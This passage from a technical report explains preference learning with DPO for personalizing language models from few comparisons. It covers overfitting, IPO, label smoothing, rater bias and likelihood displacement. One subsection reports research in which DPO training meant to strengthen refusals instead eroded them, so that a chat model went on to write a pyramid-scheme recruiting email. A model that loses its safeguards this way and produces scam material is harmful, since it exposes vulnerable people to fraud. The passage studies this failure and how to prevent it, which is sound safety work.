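A developer can also use a few real choices to label many more pairs automatically. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) run pairs of answers through a language model and train a simple classifier on its internal activations to recognize the preferred answer. After training on up to 500 labeled pairs, the classifier labels about 50,000 more, and DPO trains on those. This worked better than running DPO directly on the 500 pairs, although on one dataset the classifier was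 right only about 60% of the time. The method is for groups rather than individuals, and 500 pairs is ten times what the email user might give in two months.

The comparisons she gives will also go out of date. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) artificially altered some PRISM users' tastes and found that a model that had stopped learning then did worse than random selection at choosing answers. Their method discards what it has learned only where its predictions start to fail. If the email user moves to a job with more formal clients, the program could relearn her taste in tone and keep what it has learned about length.

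### Results by number of comparisons

The table compares the main results. "Prediction" means a reward model or similar scorer ranked existing answers, and "writing" means someone judged new answers.

| Pairs per user | Method | Trained with DPO? | Kind of user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 conversations | Meta reward modeling | No | Real, PRISM | Prediction: 65.2%, against 64.2% pooled |
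| 15 | PReF | No | Real, 28 volunteers | Writing: preferred to GPT-4o 67% of the time |
| 24 | CODuel | No, chooses between prompts | Simulated students | Writing: 23–26% less shortfall than learning from scratch |
| 30 | GPO | No | Simulated, Personal-LLM | Prediction: 83%, against 74% pooled |
| 50 | Meta reward modeling | No | Real, hired raters | Prediction: 69.6%, against 67.8% pooled |
| 50–64 choices among 3 or 4 answers | Plain DPO for each user | Yes | Simulated | Writing: preferred to the untrained model 75.3% of the time |
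| 50–64 choices among 3 or 4 answers | FaST with online DPO | Yes | Simulated | Writing: preferred to the untrained model 77.8% of the time |
| Over 500 | Separate reward model | No | Simulated | Prediction: full accuracy, which PReF matched with about 25 times less data |
| 1,000 | Separate reward model | No | Simulated, P-SOUPS | Prediction: 74%, against 50% pooled |
| 35,000 | Separate reward model | No | Real, hired raters | Prediction: 62%, against 64% pooled |
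| Not stated | MPG-DPO | Yes | Language model as user | Writing: win rates 1.0–1.9 points above online DPO |

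## Overfitting to a few comparisons or a few raters

An adapter trained on the email user's fifty pairs can memorize them, ranking every training pair correctly but doing little better than chance on her next email. If a handful of people made most of the comparisons, a pooled model may predict those people's new choices well but suit hardly anyone else. More comparisons from the same people reduce memorization but don't make the raters more typical, so a developer needs to know which problem the model has.

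### Why one click looks like certainty

Suppose the email user picks the draft without a greeting 80% of the time in pairs like the greeting pair. If she judged such a pair many times, the DPO loss would be lowest at a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the best margin is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when the preference is 100%.

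Suppose a user would choose one draft over another 80% of the time. If she judges the pair only once, the recorded preference is 100% for whichever draft she picks, and one time in five that is the draft she usually likes less. Asking her again helps slowly. Even after five judgments, there is a 33% chance that all five agree and the recorded preference is still 100%.

The table shows what happens to one such pair as training continues. The third column is the average loss on her future choices between similar drafts.

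| Margin | Loss on the recorded click | Loss on future choices | Log-ratio difference at beta 0.1 | At beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.513 | 10 | 2 |
| 1.39 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.649 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.007 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.000 | 100 | 20 |

As the margin grows, the loss on the recorded click keeps falling, but the loss on her future choices is lowest at a margin of 1.39. Once the margin reaches 5, the model predicts her choices worse than it did before training, because it assigns almost no probability to her choosing a greeting, although she wants one a fifth of the time.

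Beta is meant to prevent overfitting by keeping the policy near the reference model. A higher beta reduces how far the policy moves for a given margin, but the margin has no limit, so neither does the movement. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that if one answer always wins, the best policy never produces the other, whatever beta is. In practice, beta still affects how quickly the policy moves away from the reference model, and the number of training steps determines how far it gets.

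They showed this with a toy problem that has three possible answers. The data contained one comparison for each pair of answers, and the three comparisons ranked the answers consistently. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy gave the top answer every time at every beta they tried.

RLHF has the same problem in theory, because a reward model also fits a single click best when the gap between the two scores is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularize the reward model and usually leave it somewhat underfitted, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still works. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

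Unlike in the toy problem, the pairs in a language model share weights, so two contradictory clicks on similar drafts can limit each other's margins. This offers little protection with one user's data. An adapter of 4.19 million weights, the size in the earlier storage example, has about 84,000 weights for each of fifty pairs. It can probably learn some quirk of wording that ranks each pair as she did, even if she chose by tossing a coin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that DPO can keep widening margins when the labels are nearly separable, meaning the model can rank almost every training pair correctly.

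### IPO: a fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), the alternative loss that Singh and colleagues used in FSPO. IPO replaces an answer's score in the RLHF objective with the probability that it is preferred to a randomly drawn answer. Because a probability can't exceed 1, a preference that is certain no longer produces an infinite score.

Take two emails that the program draws equally often, where the user always prefers the blunt one. Half the time the blunt email meets the courteous one and wins. The other half it meets itself, which counts as a 50% chance. It therefore beats a random draw 75% of the time, and the courteous email does so 25% of the time. If $g$ is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the best policy has

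$$g = \frac{0.75 - 0.25}{\beta} = \frac{1}{2\beta}$$

With beta at 0.1, the target is 5. If the reference model wrote the two emails equally often, the best policy writes the blunt one 99.3% of the time. With beta at 1, it does so 62% of the time. DPO would push the blunt email's share to 100% in both cases.

IPO's loss for a recorded pair is the squared distance between $g$ and this target. In the earlier example of two invoice reminders, the preferred reminder gained 1 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 4, so $g$ was 5. IPO would stop there with a loss of zero, but DPO would continue because its loss was still 0.474.

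If the user judges similar pairs repeatedly and picks the same side with probability $p$, the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of $5(2p - 1)$, which is 3 for an 80% preference and 0 for no preference. But with a single comparison, the target is 5 whether the user hated the rejected draft or could hardly tell the two apart.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the target also depends on the probabilities the reference model gives the two drafts. If the reference model gives the rejected draft a log-probability 8 higher than the preferred one's, IPO stops when the gap is 3, with the rejected draft still 20 times as probable. That may be acceptable when the gap merely reflects length, but less so when it comes from a strong habit that she dislikes.

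IPO also controls only the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this doesn't keep either answer's own probability near its starting value. With a target difference of 5, the preferred draft's log-probability could fall by 10 and the rejected one's by 15, and the IPO loss would be zero.

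In the toy problem, IPO stayed close to the reference model when beta was high. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work. IPO did slightly better than DPO in FSPO's language model experiments. Those experiments used more than a million synthetic preferences, so they don't test how IPO performs with little data.

### Label smoothing: a little doubt about every click

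Label smoothing keeps the DPO loss but treats each recorded choice as if it had a small chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1 - \varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(m) = 1 - \varepsilon$, so the best margin is $\ln((1 - \varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, this is ln 9, or about 2.2. This is the same rule from Wills and colleagues, applied to a preference of 90% instead of 100%.

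Smoothing makes beta effective again, because the margin is now finite. But a finite margin can still allow a very large change, as a comparison of what each loss aims for after one click shows:

| Loss | Log-ratio difference at the minimum | Change in the odds between the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, any beta | Infinite | Infinite |
| Smoothing of 0.1, beta 0.1 | 22 | 3.5 billion times |
| Smoothing of 0.1, beta 0.5 | 4.4 | 81 times |
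| IPO, beta 0.1 | 5 | 148 times |
| IPO, beta 0.5 | 1 | 2.7 times |

If a developer turns on smoothing and leaves beta at 0.1, a short training run may therefore never reach the limit that smoothing sets. To match IPO's target of 5 at that beta, the developer would have to set $\varepsilon$ to about 0.38, which means assuming that the user's clicks are only slightly better than guesses.

Smoothing prevents the model from learning strong preferences. If she would reject "Hello Sam" 99% of the time, the loss still pulls the prediction back to 90%. Smoothing also assumes the same error rate for every pair, although she is far more likely to misjudge two similar drafts than to pick one that gets her name wrong.

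rDPO, which Liu and colleagues list among the DPO variants for noisy labels, looks similar but has the opposite effect here. Like smoothing, it assumes that a label has some probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. But it subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1 - \varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

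Over many pairs, the subtraction corrects for the flipped labels on average. But on a pair judged only once, the loss falls without bound as the margin grows. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and a margin of 5, the pair's gradient weight is still 0.13, about twenty times its weight under DPO. This loss was designed for noisy labels, but it can make memorization worse when there are few labels.

Neither IPO nor smoothing affects what the model learns from a pair. In the earlier invoice example, the user picked the long, polite reminder because the short one had the wrong invoice number. With IPO, the model still becomes more polite as a result, though by a limited amount.

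### Learning the raters' habits

In pooled data, the prompt often indicates who made a choice. Suppose a company hires two raters. One judges all the emails to suppliers and picks the longer draft 90% of the time, while the other judges all the answers about code and picks the shorter one 90% of the time. The model learns to favor long emails and short answers about code, so it correctly predicts 90% of the two raters' new choices. If the company's customers are evenly split on length in both subjects, the model correctly predicts only 50% of their choices.

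A prompt's wording and length can identify a rater, just as its topic can. Where people write their own prompts, as in PRISM, one person may type a few words in lowercase and another may write full paragraphs. If the first person likes terse answers, the model can learn to answer short prompts tersely. This helps her but not other people who write short prompts and want longer answers.

This problem is older than DPO. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant examined three language-understanding datasets. Models did better when given the identity of the worker who wrote each example, and often did worse on examples by workers not represented in the training data. The researchers recommended testing on examples from people who had not contributed to the training data. Their workers wrote examples instead of choosing between answers, but the recommendation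 applies equally to preferences.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, worked out how the number of raters and the number of comparisons per rater contribute to the error. Suppose $R$ raters drawn at random from the population each make $n$ comparisons. For a given preference model with a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap between its loss on these data and its average loss across the population is, with probability $1 - \delta$, at most

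$$\frac{1}{3R}\left[a + \sqrt{a^2 + 18aR\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad a = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same rater, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies between raters. More comparisons per rater shrink only $V_{\text{within}}$. To see the effect, take invented variances of 0.04 within raters and 0.01 between them, with $\delta$ at 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 comparisons:

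| Raters | Comparisons each | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With ten raters, even an unlimited number of comparisons would leave the bound at 0.273. The bound is a worst case, so ten raters may do better, especially if the company chose them to be varied. This bound applies to a model fixed in advance. Barreto and colleagues prove a looser bound for a model chosen by training, which depends on the numbers of raters and comparisons in the same way.

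The formula measures how well the training loss represents the population, not how low the loss is, so the last row doesn't mean that one comparison per person is best for personalization. The model needs several choices from the same person to learn how people differ.

### Tests on 500 new users

Barreto and colleagues then trained a reward model of the same form as PReF, with shared scores and personal weights. They used about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and simulated the raters. Each rater liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length, its share of adverbs, and how often neighboring words alliterate. They trained the model on choices from between 20 and 100 raters and tested it on another 500.

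Training on more raters made the model better at predicting new users' choices, while its accuracy for the training raters tended to fall. A developer who tested only on the original raters could therefore conclude that adding people had made the model worse. In another experiment, the raters came from a population with different tastes than the users, and this mismatch hurt a pooled model much more than the personalized one.

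The same study shows the danger of fitting a person to too few choices. With 60 training raters, a pooled model that ignored the user was right 62.6% of the time. The personalized model's accuracy depended on how many pairs the new user had judged:

| Pairs from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five pairs or fewer, the pooled model would have been a better choice than personalization. With ten, personalization was clearly worthwhile, but only if the shared scores came from data that recorded who made each choice. Fitting personal weights to the pooled model's internal features with ten pairs gave 62.9%, practically the same as no personalization.

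These raters never misclick and their tastes are exact sums of 13 properties, so real people would need more pairs. The experiments also didn't use DPO, and Cai and colleagues found much smaller gains with real people.

### Telling the failures apart

Neither failure shows up in the training accuracy, so the developer has to hold out some choices before training. How she splits the choices determines which failure she can detect.

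- **By prompt.** All pairs with the same or nearly the same prompt go on one side. Where a method makes many pairs from one text, as DITTO makes 70 from seven emails, the developer has to split by email. Otherwise the test pairs contain preferred answers that the model has already memorized.
- **By date.** The model trains on earlier choices and predicts later ones, which is how the user will experience it. A drop here that doesn't appear in the split by prompt suggests that her taste or her work has changed.
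- **By rater.** Everything from some raters stays out of training. If the model adapts to each person, it may use a few of a new rater's pairs for that and must predict the rest.

The following figures are invented. They describe a pooled model trained on 1,000 pairs from five raters, with 200 pairs in each test.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training pairs | 100% |
| Same raters, new prompts, same months | 62% |
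| Same raters, new prompts, two months later | 60% |
| New raters, new prompts | 51% |

The drop from 100% to 62% shows memorization, but some of the 38-point gap comes from inconsistency in the raters' own choices. Wills and colleagues show that the highest possible accuracy is the average probability that a person picks the option they are more likely to choose. If these raters would pick the same side of a pair 80% of the time, no model can exceed 80% accuracy on new pairs, and a training accuracy of 100% is a sign that the model has learned their mistakes.

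The drop from 62% to 51% shows that what the model learned applies only to these five people. The two-point drop over time is too small to interpret, since each figure has a margin of error of about seven points. The margin for new raters is even larger if the 200 pairs come from only two people, so ten pairs from each of twenty people would be better.

DPO can also do poorly on new prompts because the Bradley-Terry model can't represent the user's preferences, which is a separate problem from overfitting. The model requires the log-odds of preferences to add up. If someone prefers blunt to warm 73% of the time and warm to formal 73% of the time, the model implies that she prefers blunt to formal 88% of the time. If the real figure is 75%, DPO can't fit all three, even though her order of preference is consistent. Wills and colleagues prove that neither more data nor a larger model removes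 this error.

For a single user's adapter, the split by rater tests whether the adapter has learned anything specific to that user. The developer can test the email user's adapter on her colleagues' choices. If it predicts theirs as well as hers, it has learned what most people like, which she could have had without supplying any pairs. It also helps to read the model's output, because P-DPO produced empty summaries for raters whose choices it predicted well.

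### Fewer steps, fewer weights and other people's pairs

Stopping early is the simplest remedy for memorization. In the table above, training should stop near a margin of 1.39, where the loss on future choices is lowest. The email user has too few pairs to find that point. If she sets aside ten of her fifty, the accuracy on them has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. A service with 200 users could set aside five pairs from each, find the number of training steps that works best across all 1,000 pairs, and use it for everyone.

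In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested several of these remedies, though on survey answers and without DPO. Their method trains one adapter on everyone's answers and breaks it into its main directions. Each user then gets a small matrix that reweights those directions, plus a rank-one addition of their own. The data came from the 200 most active respondents in each of five surveys, with roughly 20 to 40 answers per person. The table shows accuracy on new questions for the standard settings and three changes to them.

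| Survey | Standard (5 epochs, shared rank 64) | 10 epochs | Shared rank 8 | Personal addition of rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 68.8% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| Trust in science | 78.6% | 76.9% | 76.5% | 77.6% |
| Family and relationships | 65.4% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Economic inequality | 49.9% | 50.4% | 48.8% | 49.8% |
| General Social Survey | 46.1% | 43.6% | 50.7% | 44.5% |

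Training for ten epochs (passes over the training data) instead of five lowered accuracy by one to two and a half points on three surveys and raised it slightly on the other two. Li, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model begins to overfit after a few epochs. The results somewhat support this, but each test had only about 600 to 1,000 answers, so a one-point change is weak evidence.

Reducing the shared adapter from rank 64 to rank 8, which also shrinks each user's matrix, helped a lot on the General Social Survey but hurt on three of the other surveys. Enlarging the purely personal part from rank one to rank eight didn't improve accuracy on any survey. A developer with little data per user should therefore keep the personal part small, but the best size for the shared part must be found by testing.

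Aplaud's more compact version also beat OPPU on all five surveys and on movie tags, with about 2% as many personal weights. OPPU trains a full separate adapter for each user on top of a shared one. The comparison favors Aplaud somewhat, because the researchers tried nine starting values for one of its settings and reported the best result, without saying whether they chose that value on separate data.

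Pooled data mattered most when users had given few answers. With all of a user's training data, Aplaud beat the pooled adapter by 3 points on gender and leadership and by 7 on trust in science. With a tenth of that data, or only a few answers per person, it fell 2 to 3 points below the pooled adapter. A service could reasonably give new users the pooled model and switch to a personal model only when the personal model predicts their held-out choices better.

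A developer can also mix other people's pairs into a user's DPO training. Suppose the email user always picks the short draft, other people pick it 30% of the time, and her pairs have a share $\lambda$ of the total weight. For similar drafts, the loss is lowest where

$$\sigma(m) = \lambda + 0.3(1 - \lambda)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the model predicts a 65% chance that she picks the short draft, and the margin is 0.62 instead of infinite. Other people's pairs limit the margin much as label smoothing does, but the limit reflects people's real preferences. If $\lambda$ falls below 0.29, the model favors long drafts even though she prefers short ones. Her fifty pairs would make up 1% of a pool of 5,000, so the developer has to give them extra weight.

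IPO, smoothing and early stopping don't correct for a narrow group of raters. They weaken everything the model learns from the raters, including their habits. To make the data depend less on a few people's habits, the developer can recruit more raters, have several of them judge every topic, and give each rater the same total weight, however many choices they made. The email user has the same problem if only three people supplied the 5,000 pooled pairs, because mixing in those pairs pulls her model toward those three people's tastes.

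## When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less probable during training, happens because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The loss can improve while the email user's preferred drafts become less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected drafts falls by a larger factor.

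In the earlier invoice example, the preferred reminder gained a little probability. Suppose that training, with beta still at 0.1, lowers both reminders instead:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred | −40 | −43 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −38 | −48 |
| Implicit reward, preferred | 0 | −0.3 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −1.0 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.7 |
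| Loss | 0.693 | 0.403 |

The loss is lower than the 0.474 in the earlier example, but the reminder she chose is now about 20 times less likely than before training, and the one she rejected is about 22,000 times less likely.

The problem extends beyond the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on test data and found that both preferred and rejected answers had become much less likely.

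### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when both reminders lose probability, other answers gain it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed in experiments that the probability moves to answers outside the training data. Those answers could be one of the two reminders with a word changed, or reminders that ask for the wrong amount.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used single-token answers in *Unintentional Unalignment* to see exactly which answers gain probability. Each prompt gave a statement and asked the model whether it would say such a thing. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, with one preferred and one rejected answer. They repeated this with ten prompts per setting and excluded runs in which the loss ever rose.

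| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Notable gains by words with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 96% to 27% | None |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 77% | None |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | None |
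| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Preferred words also lost probability in models that had skipped SFT, and under IPO, which likewise controls only the gap.

The rise of "Yes" was temporary. In OLMo-1B, five steps of training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 40 percentage points on average. By step 25, the largest gain was for "no" with a space in front of it, up 90 points. By step 100, nearly all the gains in all six settings had gone to forms of the preferred word. The table shows the largest falls between any two steps, not the overall change from training. But training on one user's few pairs is likely to be short, and a short run can end during such a fall.

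Razin and colleagues explain the rise of "Yes" by how a model scores tokens. A token's score is the dot product of its own vector and the hidden embedding, a vector the network computes from the prompt. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction cancels most of what the two words share, including their negative meaning. In an invented example with two dimensions, one for negation and one for how everyday a word is, "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1).

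| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 13% |
| "Never" | (3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| "Yes" | (−2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 86% |

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" is now more likely than either. In a real model, training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which pushes the probability of "No" back up.

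### The CHES score

Similar reasoning applies to whole answers. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. DPO moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so a small step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

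If $g_w$ is (2, 1) and $g_l$ is (3, 1), the preferred answer's log-probability changes by −2 and the rejected answer's by −3, so both fall while the gap between them grows by 1. A small step on a pair can make its own preferred answer less likely only if the two gradients point partly in the same direction and the rejected answer's gradient is longer.

Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which requires only running the model over each pair once. Add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and call the total $H_w$. Do the same for the rejected answer to get $H_l$. Then

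$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means the rejected answer overlaps with the preferred one more than the preferred one does with itself. The score is an approximation because it sets the coefficient for every pair of token positions to 1. In the full derivation, each pair has its own coefficient, and only about 69% of these were positive in practice.

It nevertheless predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Preferred answers lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained log-probability in groups with low scores. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement, although earlier work had attributed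 displacement to pairs with small edit distances.

Answer length strongly affects the score. Suppose every hidden embedding is the same vector of length 1. If the preferred answer has ten tokens and the rejected one has forty, the score is 10 × 40 − 10², or 300. If the lengths are reversed, it is 40 × 10 − 40², or −1,200. A length-normalized version divides the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second term by the square of the preferred answer's length, which makes both scores zero.

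### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each of roughly 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. The researchers ranked refusals above answers that complied, and used a reward model to rank two answers of the same type. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals.

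One pass of DPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts. In one case, Llama had refused in two slightly different ways to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After DPO trained it to prefer one refusal to the other, it wrote the email.

Nothing in the training pushed the model to be more helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop in refusals. But Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable, 50 times the rate in the single-word experiments. A lower rate might have led to a smaller drop.

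They compared three changes to the training. One added a supervised term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the invoice example with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the total loss is 0.693 + 4.0 = 4.693 before training and 0.403 + 4.3 = 4.703 after both reminders have become less likely. The displaced model now has the higher loss, so training would no longer favor it.

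Another change filtered the data to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The last change replaced the data with "gold" pairs from other models, in which people had labeled one answer a refusal and the other compliance.

| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred answers, Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
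| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

All three prevented the loss of refusals. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. But the preferred refusals still lost probability with filtering, so other refusals must have gained it.

The likely reason is that filtering changes what the model learns. Most of the low-scoring pairs that remain contrast a refusal with an answer that complied, so DPO widens the gap between refusing and complying. The supervised term leaves the pairs of two refusals in the data. It makes the preferred refusal's wording more likely, while the DPO loss keeps making a very similar refusal less likely.

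Training on a random 5% of the pairs would have been a useful control, since a smaller dataset can also mean less training. But dataset size probably isn't the whole explanation, because when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, refusals dropped about as much as with the full dataset.

Filtering also discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, but when more were kept, the refusals began to disappear again.

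### Rival explanations

Another explanation for the decline is that some rejected answers are already unlikely under the model. Lowering the probability of such an answer further moves probability mainly to outputs the model already favors, which researchers call the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this effect strengthens as training makes the rejected answer less likely, until the preferred answer's probability falls too. The timing fits an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), where the preferred answer's log-probability rose slowly before it fell. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, also attributes the decline to these unlikely rejected answers, or "easy negatives".

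Razin and colleagues dispute this. They prove that in the simplified model used for the original squeezing analysis, where the hidden embedding stays fixed, the preferred answer can never lose probability, because the upward push on it outweighs the squeeze. This is a good argument that squeezing alone can't lower the preferred answer's probability, but it could still contribute in a full network, where hidden embeddings change and many pairs share weights.

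The two accounts may be compatible. The preferred answer's probability falls when the two answers' gradients overlap and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. Similarity between the answers would produce the overlap, and an unlikely rejected answer would produce the longer gradient, since unlikely tokens tend to have long gradients. Even so, the accounts suggest different precautions. One is to avoid pairs that are too similar, and the other is to avoid rejected answers that are too implausible.

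Pairs can also interfere with each other. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single update on one pair raised the probability of reworded versions of the preferred answer and barely affected unrelated answers. If lowering the probability of a rejected answer also lowers that of similar answers, it can make preferred answers elsewhere in the data less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token answers, an extra pair can worsen displacement if it rejects what another pair prefers, and sometimes even if it doesn't. The email user could easily supply contradictory pairs by choosing "Best regards" for a supplier and rejecting it for a friend.

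### Newer losses

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. If $t$ is an answer's new probability divided by its reference probability, the penalty for that answer is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest when $t$ is about 0.37, not 1. This does no harm in the original objective, because the penalty covers all answers and their probabilities must add up to 1. But they prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalizes only the answers in the data. Under that objective, if some answer outside the data scores at least as well, the best policy cuts both recorded answers to 37% of their reference probability or less.

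The SquaredPO loss uses a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. In effect, it divides beta by $t$ for each answer. If the preferred reminder's log-probability stays the same and the rejected one's falls by 3, DPO has a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55. SquaredPO has a margin of 6 and a loss of 0.002, so further training would change little.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries using LoRA, and GPT-4 compared the results with the untrained model's summaries:

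| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training, but it barely improved on the untrained model. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

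*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ComPO, a method meant to learn from the pairs that filtering would discard. For pairs whose two answers are about equally likely under the reference model, ComPO makes small random changes to the model's output layer. It checks which changes make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, then combines them into an update. This improved results on several model families. The value of the discarded pairs is uncertain, because *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO has little to learn when preferred and rejected answers are nearly alike, and that the quality of the preferred answers matters most.

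DPO-Positive makes a smaller change. It adds a penalty only when the preferred answer's probability drops below the reference model's. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), about a Polish language model, describes it as especially helpful when the two answers differ by only a few edits. However, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found no clear winner among 20 versions of DPO. On grade-school math problems, a small model trained with DPO-Positive scored 53.6%, against 49.8% for plain DPO. With 19 variants compared against DPO, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

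Adding a supervised term has more support as a way to keep preferred answers from becoming less likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a length-normalized version of DPO with such a term largely avoided the decline, though the experiments didn't include a version without the term.

### When displacement is harmless

Displacement is harmless when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred answer that loses it. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement, as when probability moves from "No" to "no". They call displacement catastrophic when the answers that gain probability are much worse. They also point out that DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, where displacement must often be benign because a request has many good answers. A math problem has only a few correct answers, so almost any displacement is harmful.

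A more likely preferred answer isn't always a sign of a better model, either. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models didn't perform best when they had made the better answers as likely, and the worse ones as unlikely, as possible. A supervised term can therefore raise the probability of the preferred answers too much. With one person's fifty emails, the model might memorize their wording. DPO-Positive seems safer here because its penalty disappears once the preferred answer is back at its starting probability.

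### One user's style pairs

Displacement may be especially likely when the email user chooses between tones. In the refund pair, both drafts ask for the same refund in ten words, one bluntly and one politely. The model's hidden embeddings for them are probably similar, as they were for two refusals of the same request. If both drafts lose probability, other blunt refund requests might gain it, which would suit her, but so might emails that never ask for the refund.

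This is an inference, since Razin and colleagues didn't train on pairs that differ only in tone. Two answers that share most of their words aren't necessarily a risky pair. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) creates preferred answers by making minimal improvements to rejected ones, and Razin and colleagues found that edit distance predicted displacement poorly. A developer would do better to calculate the CHES scores than to judge pairs by eye. The user's taste for brevity may add to the risk, because pairs with a longer rejected answer tend to have high CHES scores before length normalization.

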